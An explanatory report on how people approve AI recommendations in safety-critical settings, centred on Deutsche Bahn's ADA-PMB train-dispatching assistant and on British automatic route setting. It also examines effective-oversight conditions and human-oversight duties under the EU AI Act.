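# Human approval of high-risk AI decisions in safety-critical systems, with train routing as the main example

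## What does it mean for a person to verify an AI decision?

Human approval of an AI decision means that an AI system's output has no effect until an identified person accepts it. Lawmakers and safety engineers use it where a wrong output could injure people or halt an essential service, for example in railways, aircraft, power grids and hospitals. The *approver* is the person who must accept the output. A *sign-off* is the approver's recorded consent to one specific output, given before anyone carries it out. A *recommendation* is an output that proposes an action and takes effect only if someone accepts it.

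Train routing offers a simple case. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes the design of an assistant that DB InfraGO, Germany's main rail infrastructure manager, is piloting. In an example from the design, two trains are in each other's way at a station, X. Train 1234 is on time, and train 567 is faster but three minutes late. The software detects the conflict, shows a warning symbol on a control-room screen and recommends that 567 overtake at X. Usually that means holding the slower train on a loop (a track for passing and overtaking) while the faster one goes by. A person then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

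### Dispatcher, signaller and interlocking

That recommendation has to pass through two people and one piece of equipment before it affects a train's movement. The *dispatcher* decides the order and path of trains over a wide area, often a whole corridor. The *signaller* operates the signals and the points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another) in a smaller area, and is responsible for the safety of movements there. In the design that Zieger and Richta describe, the dispatcher first accepts or rejects the overtaking. If the dispatcher accepts it, the recommendation goes to the signaller (their term is "signal setter"), who also accepts or rejects it. The two need to talk only if they disagree.

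Some lines have no separate dispatcher. Hannah Richta of DB InfraGO told Railway Gazette International that on parts of the route between Munich and Lindau, the signaller receives the recommendation, decides, carries out the safety check and authorises the movement. According to *Autopilot for Interlockings* (2025), a page from the German rail sector's digitalisation programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the person who enters a route also verifies that the train may use that track, a check unrelated to punctuality.

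The *interlocking* is the equipment that "prevents the accidental setting up of conflicting routes", as Network Rail's *Interlocking* (2016), a British glossary entry, puts it. Pachl (2021), in *Railway Signalling Principles*, lists the conditions for a safe route:

- The points are in the right position and locked, and they stay locked as long as the train has authority to run over them.
- Conflicting movements are locked out.
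- The route has protection against vehicles straying in from converging tracks.
- Every section of track that the train may enter is clear.

The interlocking applies these conditions whether a person or an automatic system requests the route. If the tail of train 1234 still blocks the main track at X, the signal for train 567 stays at stop, even if several people have accepted the overtaking.

Staff can bypass the interlocking only through special procedures. Pachl explains that when a signal fails to clear, the operator must first find out why, and may then have to secure the route by other means before authorising a train to pass the signal at stop. Outside those procedures, mistakenly approving an overtaking delays trains by minutes but does not put two trains on a collision course. Safety therefore depends less on human approval here than in fields that have no equivalent of the interlocking.

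### Three meanings of verification

A requirement to "identify and authenticate" an AI output can mean proving who the approver is, proving that the output came unaltered from the approved system, or judging that the output is correct, and each requires different evidence.

Proving who approved a decision means tying the approval to one named person, for instance through a personal login or a smart card. An investigator can then tell whether the dispatcher on duty or a colleague at the same desk approved the overtaking.

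Proving origin means showing that the recommendation on the screen is the one the approved software produced. A digital signature can do this because it is a code computed from the message and no longer matches if the message changes. It protects the dispatcher against forged or corrupted recommendations.

To judge whether the output is right, a person has to compare it with the situation on the tracks, and neither a login nor a digital signature helps with that. Suppose, with invented figures, that beyond X the two trains share a track as far as a junction, where they part. The software calculates that letting 567 overtake 1234 will make 1234 four minutes late and 567 three minutes late, seven minutes in all. Keeping 567 behind 1234 would make 567 nine minutes late, so the software recommends the overtaking. But a maintenance team has closed 567's branch at the junction, and nobody has entered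 the closure in the system. Whatever happens at X, 567 will leave the junction twelve minutes late. If 1234 goes first, it turns off on time and the total delay is twelve minutes. If 567 goes first, 1234 gets stuck behind it at the junction and loses perhaps ten minutes, which brings the total to twenty-two.

In this example the decision was wrong even though the dispatcher used the right login, the recommendation carried a valid signature, and the interlocking kept the trains apart throughout. Missing data about closures is a realistic worry. Railway Gazette International reports that the German assistant depends on accurate data, especially about maintenance and track closures.

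Legal scholars have begun to make the same distinction. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta treats traceability as a matter of evidence, separate from the conditions of control. On this view, a person can sign off on a decision that someone or something else effectively controlled. An *approval record*, the stored evidence of who approved what, when and on what information, helps a court determine whether the signer had effective control, but it does not give the signer that control.

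### Sign-off, veto, monitoring and later review

What a person can prevent depends on when they can step in. SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, hosts a scale of automation levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its recommendation "when and if the human approves", which is sign-off. At level 6, the person has a limited time to stop the computer before it acts, which is a *veto*. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 8, it informs the person only on request. At these last two levels, the person can only interrupt an action under way or review a finished one.

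| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | What the person can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | The output has no effect | Any wrong output that the person recognises |
| Veto | The output takes effect when the time runs out | A wrong output that the person recognises in time |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | The output takes effect and the action continues | Harm that has not yet happened when the person notices |
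| Review afterwards | The effects stand | A repetition, and any consequences that someone can still reverse |

Sign-off and veto can look identical on a screen, since both may show a proposal and a countdown, but they differ in what happens when the dispatcher doesn't respond. If a dispatcher has four conflicts to settle at once and never gets to the one at X, train 567 stays behind train 1234 under sign-off, whereas under a veto the overtaking goes ahead without anyone having looked at it. The German assistant displays the time left for carrying out each recommendation, but the software cannot act on its own when that time runs out, so it still requires sign-off.

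A person who monitors an AI's decisions has less power to reverse them as time passes. Pachl notes that cancelling a route is always safe while no train is approaching its signal. Once a train is approaching, the signaller must first put the signal back to stop. Some railways then enforce a waiting time before the route releases, and on the others the signaller must make sure the train has stopped. After 567 has passed X, nobody can undo the overtaking. Monitoring also demands steady attention from someone who rarely has anything to do. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which can be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

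Later review can restore a wrongly refused welfare payment. It cannot recover the ten minutes the passengers lost, but it can reveal that the closure was missing from the data feed, so that someone can repair the feed before the next train.

Sign-off covers only what the software recommends. If the software overlooks the conflict at X, the dispatcher has no recommendation to accept or reject, so somebody also has to watch the traffic itself. German dispatchers already have that duty. *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (AI in dispatching for a more modern railway; Richta and Deutsch, 2024) lists monitoring the execution of decisions among their tasks, along with determining the order of trains.

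### Conditions for an effective check

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) takes up the committee's point that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Together with the railway case, these points give five conditions: independent information, competence, time, authority to refuse, and a safe result if the reviewer refuses.

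Independent information is the hardest of these to judge from outside. At present, a dispatcher who receives a recommendation from the German assistant looks up the two trains in the central control system before deciding. This check may not be independent, because the assistant takes its main data feed from the existing dispatching tools. A closure that is missing from the feed may well be missing from the dispatcher's screen too, so the dispatcher would see no discrepancy. The signaller who took the maintenance team's phone call has information from another source and can stop the mistake. Zieger and Richta expect dispatchers and signallers to keep telephoning each other about decisions that rest on better local knowledge.

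Colorado has written a version of this condition into rules on automated decisions about people. In August 2026 the Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) already accepted evidence of "judgment independent of" the system's output. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), written from an employer's point of view, quotes the adopted rules. Their test is whether someone with the necessary time, authority and expertise reviewed substantial information other than the output. A hiring manager who interviews candidates and reads their work samples can probably show such a review, but one who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot. The rules are not yet final, and a court order has put enforcement on hold.

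Competence means knowing enough to recognise a bad output and to see what would be better. Sterz and colleagues call this epistemic access. On their account, the person can be unsure about parts of the situation but must know enough to reduce the risk. For the overtaking, that includes knowing the line beyond X and which facts the software tends to lack. People with this knowledge may be hard to find. Richta and Deutsch list the loss of expertise and a shortage of skilled staff among the problems of German dispatching. They also list high workload under time pressure, especially during disruptions. Recommendations arrive fastest then, so the approver has the least time for each.

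Authority to refuse depends on both the equipment and the organisation. Sterz and colleagues do not count people as having it if they can only watch, or if they have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody acts on their objections. Crick makes a similar point about an override that an organisation discourages in practice. A dispatcher who must justify every rejection to a manager, but never an acceptance, has a good reason not to use the reject button. Evidence recognised under Colorado's rules includes a past decision that went against the system's output, which at least shows that refusal was possible.

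An approver who can refuse must also want to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues therefore include "fitting intentions" among their conditions, along with self-control, which means that the person can decide freely, stay attentive and follow through. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on their account and suggests that designers can help by making the work motivating and satisfying, although design cannot rule out people with conflicting interests.

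Finally, rejecting a decision must leave the system in a safe state. Railways meet this condition unusually well because a signal that protects points normally shows stop, so the train waits if nobody sets a route. Rejecting the overtaking at X leaves 567 behind 1234 and causes some delay. An aircraft can't stop and wait in the same way, so a pilot who rejects a recommended manoeuvre is still flying towards whatever prompted it. Where refusal is itself dangerous, the approver needs a prepared alternative as well as a reject button. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a stop function that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

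### Automation bias, catch rate and false rejection rate

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine fails to report. At X, the person approving the decision might accept the overtaking because the software usually gets these right, or overlook a conflict because no warning symbol appeared.

Two numbers describe how well an approver performs. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs the approver rejects. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs the approver rejects. Both are needed, because an approver who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but makes the software useless.

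Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a dispatcher rejects 15 of those 20 along with 49 of the 980 correct ones. The dispatcher's catch rate is 75 percent and the false rejection rate is 5 percent, but 49 of the 64 rejections are mistakes. A colleague who accepts all 1,000 without reading them has a catch rate of zero but makes the right decision 98 percent of the time, compared with 94.6 percent for the first dispatcher.

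## How is AI-assisted train routing approved today?

The assistant that would recommend the overtaking at X is called ADA-PMB, from the German for automatic dispatching assistance. It issues recommendations every minute.

### From snapshot to recommendation

ADA-PMB begins with data from DB's operations centres: a detailed map of the tracks and signals, a list of closures and other restrictions, the timetable, the latest train positions and the routes that the interlockings have already set. Zieger and Richta explain that it uses this data to work out which paths and speeds each train could use. It treats speed as a choice between set profiles, such as running through at full speed or braking to a stop at the next signal. In their simplified example, a single stretch between two signals has ten such profiles.

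An optimisation program then searches for the combination of paths, speed profiles and train orders that minimises total delay at scheduled stops, taking train priorities into account. It considers all the trains in the area together, because an overtaking that helps train 567 at X could delay a third train ten minutes later. The search may take at most 60 seconds. In slides for a railway technology colloquium, Richta (2025) gives a target of 30 seconds for suburban networks.

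The optimiser gets hints about where to look first so that it can finish in time. Traffic changes little from one run to the next, so simple rules pick out the parts of the last solution that still apply. For trains without a usable earlier solution, a machine-learning model predicts a speed profile. The model was trained on past traffic situations and the optimiser's solutions to them. The optimiser can depart from any hint, so the model mainly affects how quickly a solution is found. Richta puts the performance gain at up to about 10 percent. Her team also tested learned predictions of which trains should swap places, but these brought no significant gain and are not in use.

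A plan goes forward only if the program can prove that it is within 10 percent of the best possible one. While it searches, the program keeps track of the best plan so far and of a lower bound, meaning a total delay that no plan can beat. Suppose the best plan so far causes 100 minutes of delay. If the program has shown that no plan can cause less than 92 minutes, the gap is at most 8 percent and the plan passes. If the bound has only reached 85 minutes, the gap could be 15 percent and the plan fails, even though it may be the best possible. Zieger and Richta's example of a quality target is that at least 90 percent of runs in the peak should pass. Under such a target, one peak run in ten could end without advice.

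ADA-PMB's guarantee that a plan is nearly optimal applies only to the railway as modelled. If nobody has entered the closure of 567's branch, the guarantee is for a railway on which that branch is open. The guarantee also covers each area separately. Larger areas take longer to solve, so DB divides the network and usually plans about 20 minutes ahead. Neighbouring areas exchange results, but their calculations finish at different times, and their plans can take several runs to agree.

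Because trains keep moving during the calculation, the software compares the finished plan with the current situation and adjusts it as far as it can before turning it into recommendations. A recommendation may be to change the order of two trains, or to use a different track or line.

### Why DB chose optimisation

DB InfraGO manages tracks that competing companies use, including other parts of the DB group, and it must not discriminate between them. Zieger and Richta ruled out a purely learned model mainly for this reason. Such a model may find good solutions, but it is hard to explain why it chose one or prove that it was the best. If a competitor asks why its train had to wait, DB can show what the optimiser was minimising and how close its solution came to the minimum.

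Simple dispatching rules would be easier to explain. However, they usually settle conflicts two trains at a time, which can create new ones, and the quality of the overall result is hard to measure. Zieger and Richta also argue that purely learned models usually struggle with a mix of suburban, regional, long-distance and freight trains.

Other researchers focus more on learning. DB Regio, the group's regional train company, has tested reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in a simulated railway. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reports growing interest in this method for rail traffic. Richta's slides nevertheless present ADA-PMB as a mix of AI methods that includes optimisation and fixed rules as well as machine learning, citing the list of AI techniques in the 2021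 proposal for the EU AI Act.

### What the dispatcher and the signaller do

The recommendation appears in a separate window beside the central control system, so the dispatcher has to find the two trains in that system before deciding. If the advice seems reasonable, the dispatcher calls the signaller, who does the safety check and, if the interlocking allows it, sets the route.

The window also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which collect anonymous feedback for the developers and have no effect on the trains. In practice, the dispatcher approves a recommendation by making the telephone call.

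All this takes time, and Zieger and Richta report that recommendations go unused as a result, especially in very stressful situations with many conflicts, which is where DB most wanted the assistant to help. An unread recommendation has no effect, so 567 stays behind 1234. This fail-safe behaviour protects passengers from wrong recommendations, but it also means they don't benefit from correct ones that go unread.

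### What the Frankfurt figures show

The DB team that manages bottlenecks around Frankfurt examined how often staff followed recommendations about merging, where two lines join and one train has to go first. According to Richta, staff followed 7,183 of these recommendations, about 70 percent, and did not follow 3,048. When trains ran as ADA-PMB had suggested, they gained about 100 seconds on average, measured by the change in their lateness along the way. The effect varied widely by location and was greatest at Hanau West. It was weak at Frankfurt's main station and on the north side of Hanau, where the assessment fell at the start or end of a journey.

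These figures do not show that the advice saved 100 seconds, because dispatchers chose which advice to follow. They have more time to follow it when traffic is calm, and trains lose less time then anyway. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 recommendations come in calm periods, when trains lose no time, and 40 come during disruption, when every train loses three minutes whatever the dispatcher does. Dispatchers follow 54 of the calm-period recommendations and 16 of the others, or 70 percent overall. Trains lose an average of 41 seconds when dispatchers follow the advice and 144 seconds when they do not, a difference of 103 seconds even though the advice has no effect.

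The real advice may well have helped. DB could measure how much by withholding recommendations at random for some conflicts and comparing the trains in both groups. Richta describes the 100 seconds as a statistical estimate but doesn't explain how it accounts for the difference between calm and busy periods.

The 70 percent acceptance rate also does not measure how well dispatchers check recommendations. Some of the 3,048 recommendations they did not accept may have been wrong, and others may have been good advice that nobody had time to read. In some of the 7,183 accepted cases, the dispatcher would probably have chosen the same order without the software. To calculate a catch rate or a false rejection rate, someone would have to review a sample of these conflicts and judge which recommendations were correct.

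### The planned digital workflow

DB wants to replace these manual steps by having the dispatcher and then the signaller accept the proposed change on screen. The control system will also show the effects of the change.

Another DB project suggests how much time such a change can save. Signallers sometimes have to give drivers formal orders, for instance to slow down on a particular stretch, and used to fill in a form for each one. DB InfraGO (2026) reports in a presentation that the whole process took two to three minutes per train with the digital version in a trial west of Munich, compared with about ten minutes by hand. An overtaking needs less paperwork, so the saving is likely to be smaller.

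Replacing the call also has a disadvantage. During a call, the signaller can simply mention that a maintenance team has just asked for access to the branch, whereas on screen the signaller has to connect that request with the recommendation and then decide to reject it. The two can still call each other if they disagree, but a signaller who accepts recommendations out of habit will not notice any reason to disagree.

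DB started its pilot of the ADA-PMB assistant between Munich and Lindau in March 2025, and signallers began using it over the summer. On some stretches there, no dispatcher monitors traffic and the signaller alone decides. Signallers had not used ADA-PMB on such stretches before. They can act on good advice at once because they don't have to call a dispatcher first. But the same signaller both accepts an overtaking and makes the safety check, and nobody else reviews either decision.

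### What was in service by December 2026

DB first tried ADA-PMB on the Berlin suburban railway in 2020, where all trains run at similar speeds. Pilots with mixed traffic followed between Frankfurt and Hanau in November 2022 and between Stuttgart and Plochingen in April 2023. Zieger and Richta list six active installations, each handling between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. The Berlin pilot has since ended. In November 2025, Railway Gazette International reported that ADA-PMB was active around Frankfurt, between Munich and Lindau, between Stuttgart and Plochingen, and in North Rhine-Westphalia.

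DB then planned to move the recommendations into the dispatching screens by December 2026. This required a new control system, which DB switched on at the end of June 2025, according to an article printed after Richta's *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* (The potential of AI in railway operations, 2025). In March 2026, Taskforce zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a group the German transport ministry set up to make trains more reliable, included AI assistance for dispatchers among 22 measures for 2026 and 2027.

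There is no public confirmation yet that the December step is complete. Even if DB is on schedule, the digital workflow for accepting recommendations and passing them on is not due until 2027. ADA-PMB was therefore still limited to selected lines at the beginning of December 2026. According to the latest published accounts, dispatchers pass on their decisions by telephone.

### Automatic route setting

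British signallers have worked for decades with software that needs no approval for individual routes. *Automatic route setting* (ARS) follows the timetable, requests a route from the interlocking as each train approaches, and decides which train goes first when some are late. *Automatic route setting requirements specification (TM-SE-007)* (Annis, 1981) describes a system that British Rail proposed to test on the Brighton line. DB's "Autopilot for Interlockings" project has a similar aim.

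Under ARS, the signaller monitors the system and can intervene. Signallers have less warning than under a veto, because ARS does not show which route it is about to set and they have to predict it. If they disagree, they can set a different route first or switch ARS off for part of the area. Modern Railways' *Informed Sources* calls ARS an early form of artificial intelligence and recalls complaints from signallers that it does not do what they would have done. It also mentions evidence to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train collision that the ingenuity of ARS could cause difficulties for drivers at Paddington, since an unexpected route through a busy station can be disconcerting.

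Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 experienced signallers in four British signalling centres. In each 90-minute session, the observer recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing. On average, signallers spent 48 percent of the time monitoring, 9 percent intervening and 22 percent in quiet time, when they chatted, read or made tea. Nobody left the desk for as long as three minutes. Individuals differed widely, even at the same workstation with almost the same trains. One spent 16 percent of the session monitoring and another spent 73 percent.

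Signallers who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted ARS and understood why it made its decisions. The researchers conclude that understanding may matter more for trust in a real control room than in laboratory experiments, where reliability matters most. The evidence is thin, since they compared only eight people who intervened little with five who intervened a lot. They also did not record whether the interventions were right. A signaller who rarely intervenes may know ARS well enough to leave it alone, or may be missing its mistakes. Signallers with more quiet time were also more likely to trust an ARS decision when they were uncertain about it themselves, which is a little worrying.

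*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, reports a simulator experiment that gives a better idea of what happens when conditions change. Six signallers from a large London signal box handled the same half hour of traffic in three ways: setting every route by hand, using fixed routes that send all trains the same way until someone cancels them, and using ARS. After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a scale from one to nine, and the simulator scored the result against the timetable.

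| Way of working | Average workload before the closure | Average workload after the closure | Timetable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75 percent |
| Fixed routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82 percent |
| ARS | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85 percent |

ARS kept the workload lowest throughout and produced the best scores. But the closure more than doubled the workload under ARS, while adding only about a quarter for signallers setting routes by hand. Signallers using ARS suddenly had to route trains around the platform and place "reminders", electronic blocks that prevent anyone from setting a route to or from a signal. They were busiest when the software most needed supervision. With six participants, the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern fits what DB reports about its dispatchers.

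The reminders also offer a way to deal with the closed branch beyond X. Once a signaller has blocked it, the equipment rejects every route into it, so nobody has to notice the problem again each time the software makes a recommendation.

Staff do not always leave automatic route setting switched on. *Intelligent Decision-Making on the Use of Support Commands in Automatic Route Setting* (2026) finds that the software set 43 percent of train routes at 62 stations in the Czech Republic, but made 96 percent of changes to train numbers, a function that dispatchers can switch on separately. In the paper's survey of staff, two respondents with more than 30 years' experience wanted no new automation, and one of them did not use automatic route setting because of its "unreliability".

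### Autonomous route setting

A European research project aims to go further. In *Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies*, Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano (2025) distinguish automatic systems, which follow predefined rules, from autonomous ones, which receive a goal, work out how to achieve it and learn from experience. By their definition, an autonomous system does not have to let anyone override it.

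Their actual proposal is more cautious. It keeps a person as a fallback, and they acknowledge that the systems under consideration are highly automated at best. They also recommend adding an automatic check that would assess the local situation in real time and verify decisions from central control. This check could take over part of an approver's work if it had its own source of information, but if it relied on the same closure list as the software it was checking, it would make the same mistake at X. The project planned a theoretical evaluation followed by a laboratory demonstration, so there is no operating experience to compare with ARS.

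### What a person adds to the interlocking

ARS can work without human approval because the interlocking checks every route it requests. That protection is missing when staff use special procedures to bypass the interlocking, as a signaller did before two trains collided at Bad Aibling in Germany in 2016. The Czech researchers think railways will probably never fully automate safety-critical commands of this kind. Once a dispatcher has issued such a command, no equipment can detect a mistake in it. For ordinary routes, a person is useful mainly for having information that the interlocking lacks.

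The interlocking detects trains, so a track closed for maintenance looks clear even with a team working on it, unless someone has blocked it. ADA-PMB can receive planned maintenance data from the timetable planners and late changes from regional control centres. Richta warns that people often enter such data by hand and make mistakes, and that automatic checks catch only some of them. She is also concerned that people tend to lose all confidence in software once they have seen it fail. A dispatcher who has seen ADA-PMB recommend a closed branch might begin to reject good advice too, which would raise the false rejection rate.

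A person may also know whether a particular train can use a particular track. A conventional interlocking will lock a route for an electric train even if the track has no overhead wires. ADA-PMB works out the possible paths for each train, but it relies on recorded data. If the record lists train 1234 as shorter than it is, the software could send it into a loop that is too short. Its tail would then block the main track, the interlocking would hold train 567 at the signal, and both trains would be stuck. A signaller can prevent this only if they know the train's real length from another source.

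Neither the interlocking nor ADA-PMB checks for people on the track. Taskforce zuverlässige Bahn includes faster procedures for people and animals on the line among its 22 measures. A dispatcher in a control room usually can't see people on the track and depends on a call from a driver or the police, but signallers can look for themselves where there are cameras. In one of the centres that Balfe and colleagues visited, signallers had to lower the barriers at level crossings for each train and confirm on a screen that the crossing was clear. This took between 3 and 9 percent of their time and did not involve ARS. Checking the screen is more independent than accepting a recommendation, because the signaller looks at the crossing rather than at the software's calculations.

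Individual approval is least useful for ensuring fairness between train companies. Suppose one plan for X causes 100 minutes of total delay and makes a DB competitor's train wait, while another causes 104 minutes and makes a DB train wait. If the optimiser has shown that no plan can cause less than 95 minutes of delay, both are within the 10 percent limit. A dispatcher who sees one recommendation at a time cannot tell whether the software usually makes the competitor wait. To find out, someone has to examine the model's priorities and compare thousands of decisions. According to Railway Gazette International, Richta told a rail conference in November 2025 that the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, carries out rigorous checks to prevent bias towards DB trains.

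Dispatchers could also add their own bias, for instance by rejecting advice more often when it delays a DB train. A regulator that checked only the software would miss this. DB could check for it in the Frankfurt data by breaking down the 7,183 followed and 3,048 unfollowed recommendations by train company.

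## Which laws require a person to approve, and what exactly do they ask?

Few laws require a person to approve each output of an AI system. Most require only that someone can oversee the system and step in. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains both types of rule, but neither directly binds a railway that uses AI to decide which train goes first.

The Act's main duties apply to *high-risk* systems, a category based on a system's purpose. The *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, has some of these duties. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, has others. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, a company that develops software for its own use can also be a provider. An infrastructure manager that built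 its own high-risk system could therefore have both sets of duties.

### The ability to oversee

Article 14, in the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
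- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

An overseer can have all these abilities and never use them. Suppose Article 14 applied to software that sets the routes at X by itself. The provider may well comply if the signaller can see that train 567 is about to overtake, knows when the software tends to go wrong and can block the route, even if the signaller is busy elsewhere and nobody looks at the overtaking. Sign-off, a veto or monitoring could each satisfy the article. Review afterwards would not be enough on its own, because people must be able to intervene while the system is running.

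The article's last paragraph, on biometric identification, requires people to confirm an output before anyone acts on it. The drafters left this duty out of the general rule, which suggests that the general rule doesn't require sign-off. A regulator could still read it more strictly, because oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. In a field without an interlocking, where an irreversible output might kill someone, a regulator could conclude that only sign-off is enough.

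Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of wrong outputs they must catch. The word "effectively" gives a regulator some room to ask for evidence that people do reject wrong outputs.

### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Of the five conditions for an effective check, this requirement covers competence and authority, and the stop function in Article 14 covers a safe result. Time is covered only if it counts as part of "support". Neither article expressly requires overseers to have information from a source other than the AI system, so a dispatcher who sees the same incomplete closure list as the software could meet the legal standard.

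Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, which can make human approval a legal duty even though the Act has no general requirement for it. Article 14 lets a provider meet its obligations partly by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. If the instructions for a high-risk system require a qualified person to accept every output, a deployer breaches Article 26 by letting outputs through unread. The deployer can still organise its own staff and resources, for instance by choosing who is on duty.

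Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor operation. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. For most systems, however, the Act does not expressly require the log to show who accepted an output. If a dispatcher approved a recommendation by telephone, as German dispatchers do now, the log might include the recommendation but not the call.

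Two other duties in Article 26 affect approvers. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system at the workplace. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An approver's repeated rejections of the same kind of error may give the deployer that reason, but only if somebody collects them.

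### Two people for a biometric match

The Act's clearest approval duty concerns *remote biometric identification*, which means comparing people's faces or other features with a database to recognise them, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Article 14(5) prohibits the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

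Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, in a country whose law allows such a system. Under Article 14(5), the staff may not turn the visitor away on the basis of the match until two qualified people have "separately" confirmed it. These two people approve only the identification, and neither is required to judge whether turning the visitor away is the right response. The article also leaves unclear whether "separately" means that the second person must not know the first person's answer, which could affect how much the second check adds.

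Article 12 does require the log here to identify the people who took part in the verification. The log must also record the period of use, the reference database and the input data that led to the match. An investigator could then trace the stadium's decision to two people.

The two-person rule has a wide exemption for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where applying the rule would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, so national legislators could remove much of the rule's practical effect. An exempt agency must still comply with the rest of Article 14.

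Under Article 26, police must also request authorisation from a court or an administrative authority when they use a system to search recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person. They must do so beforehand or within 48 hours. The first identification of a potential suspect is exempt if it rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the linked personal data. The judge or official authorises the use of the system and does not check each match. However, police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. This rule comes closer to requiring independent information than anything in Article 14, since a person who merely repeats the output arguably adds no other basis for the decision.

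### When the duties begin

None of these duties applied yet in early December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers (*Article 113 entry into force and application*).

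All the Act's rules were previously due to apply by August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains that technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products were all late. The standards matter for oversight because Article 14 is general. It requires that people be able to override a provider's system, but does not specify how quickly, from which screen or after how much training. The amended Act requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", including standards that fit the AI Act together with existing law on particular products.

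### Rail and the critical infrastructure list

Whether these rules will ever cover train routing depends first on the list in Annex III, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI that serves as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways are not listed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls the list exhaustive, so adding rail would take a formal amendment.

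This part of Annex III oddly treats trains differently from road vehicles. One example in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is an intelligent traffic control system that gives some road users priority over others. It is high-risk because a malfunction could cause collisions or block an ambulance. Software that adjusts traffic lights is also covered, but software that only analyses traffic flow is not. A program that decides which of two trains goes first is not covered, however great the danger, because trains are not road traffic. A level crossing system might be an exception, since it controls both trains and road traffic.

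Even on the roads, coverage depends on the operator. The Commission interprets the entry as applying only to AI used by organisations that their government has designated as critical entities under a separate EU directive. The same traffic-light software could therefore be high-risk in one city and not in another.

The Commission also says that a provider cannot make a listed system low-risk by requiring human involvement. A person's role matters only if it helps to show that the software does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or just improves work that someone has already finished. Otherwise, the system is high-risk because of its purpose, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow.

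The Commission's electricity examples are hard to reconcile with the general principle. The Commission treats software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown, but not if it detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because it then merely "enriches" the operator's decision. The same program could fit both descriptions, so a provider would seem to gain an advantage by stressing the operator's role, which the general principle was meant to prevent.

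The guidelines are still a draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, before the July amendments. According to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), a newsletter article from EU AI Regulation Decoded, the draft is not binding and the target for the final version is the end of 2026.

### Rail products

The Act also classifies AI as high-risk through product law. Article 6(1), reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, sets two conditions. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an outside body before it is sold or put into service. The Commission's draft mentions rail systems among the products this could cover.

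High-risk status has little direct effect for rail, however. Annex I lists the directive on rail interoperability in Section B. Under the amended Article 2(2), in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to Section B products, and Articles 12, 14 and 26 are not among them. A railway therefore cannot assume that a duty of human oversight will begin on 2 August 2028.

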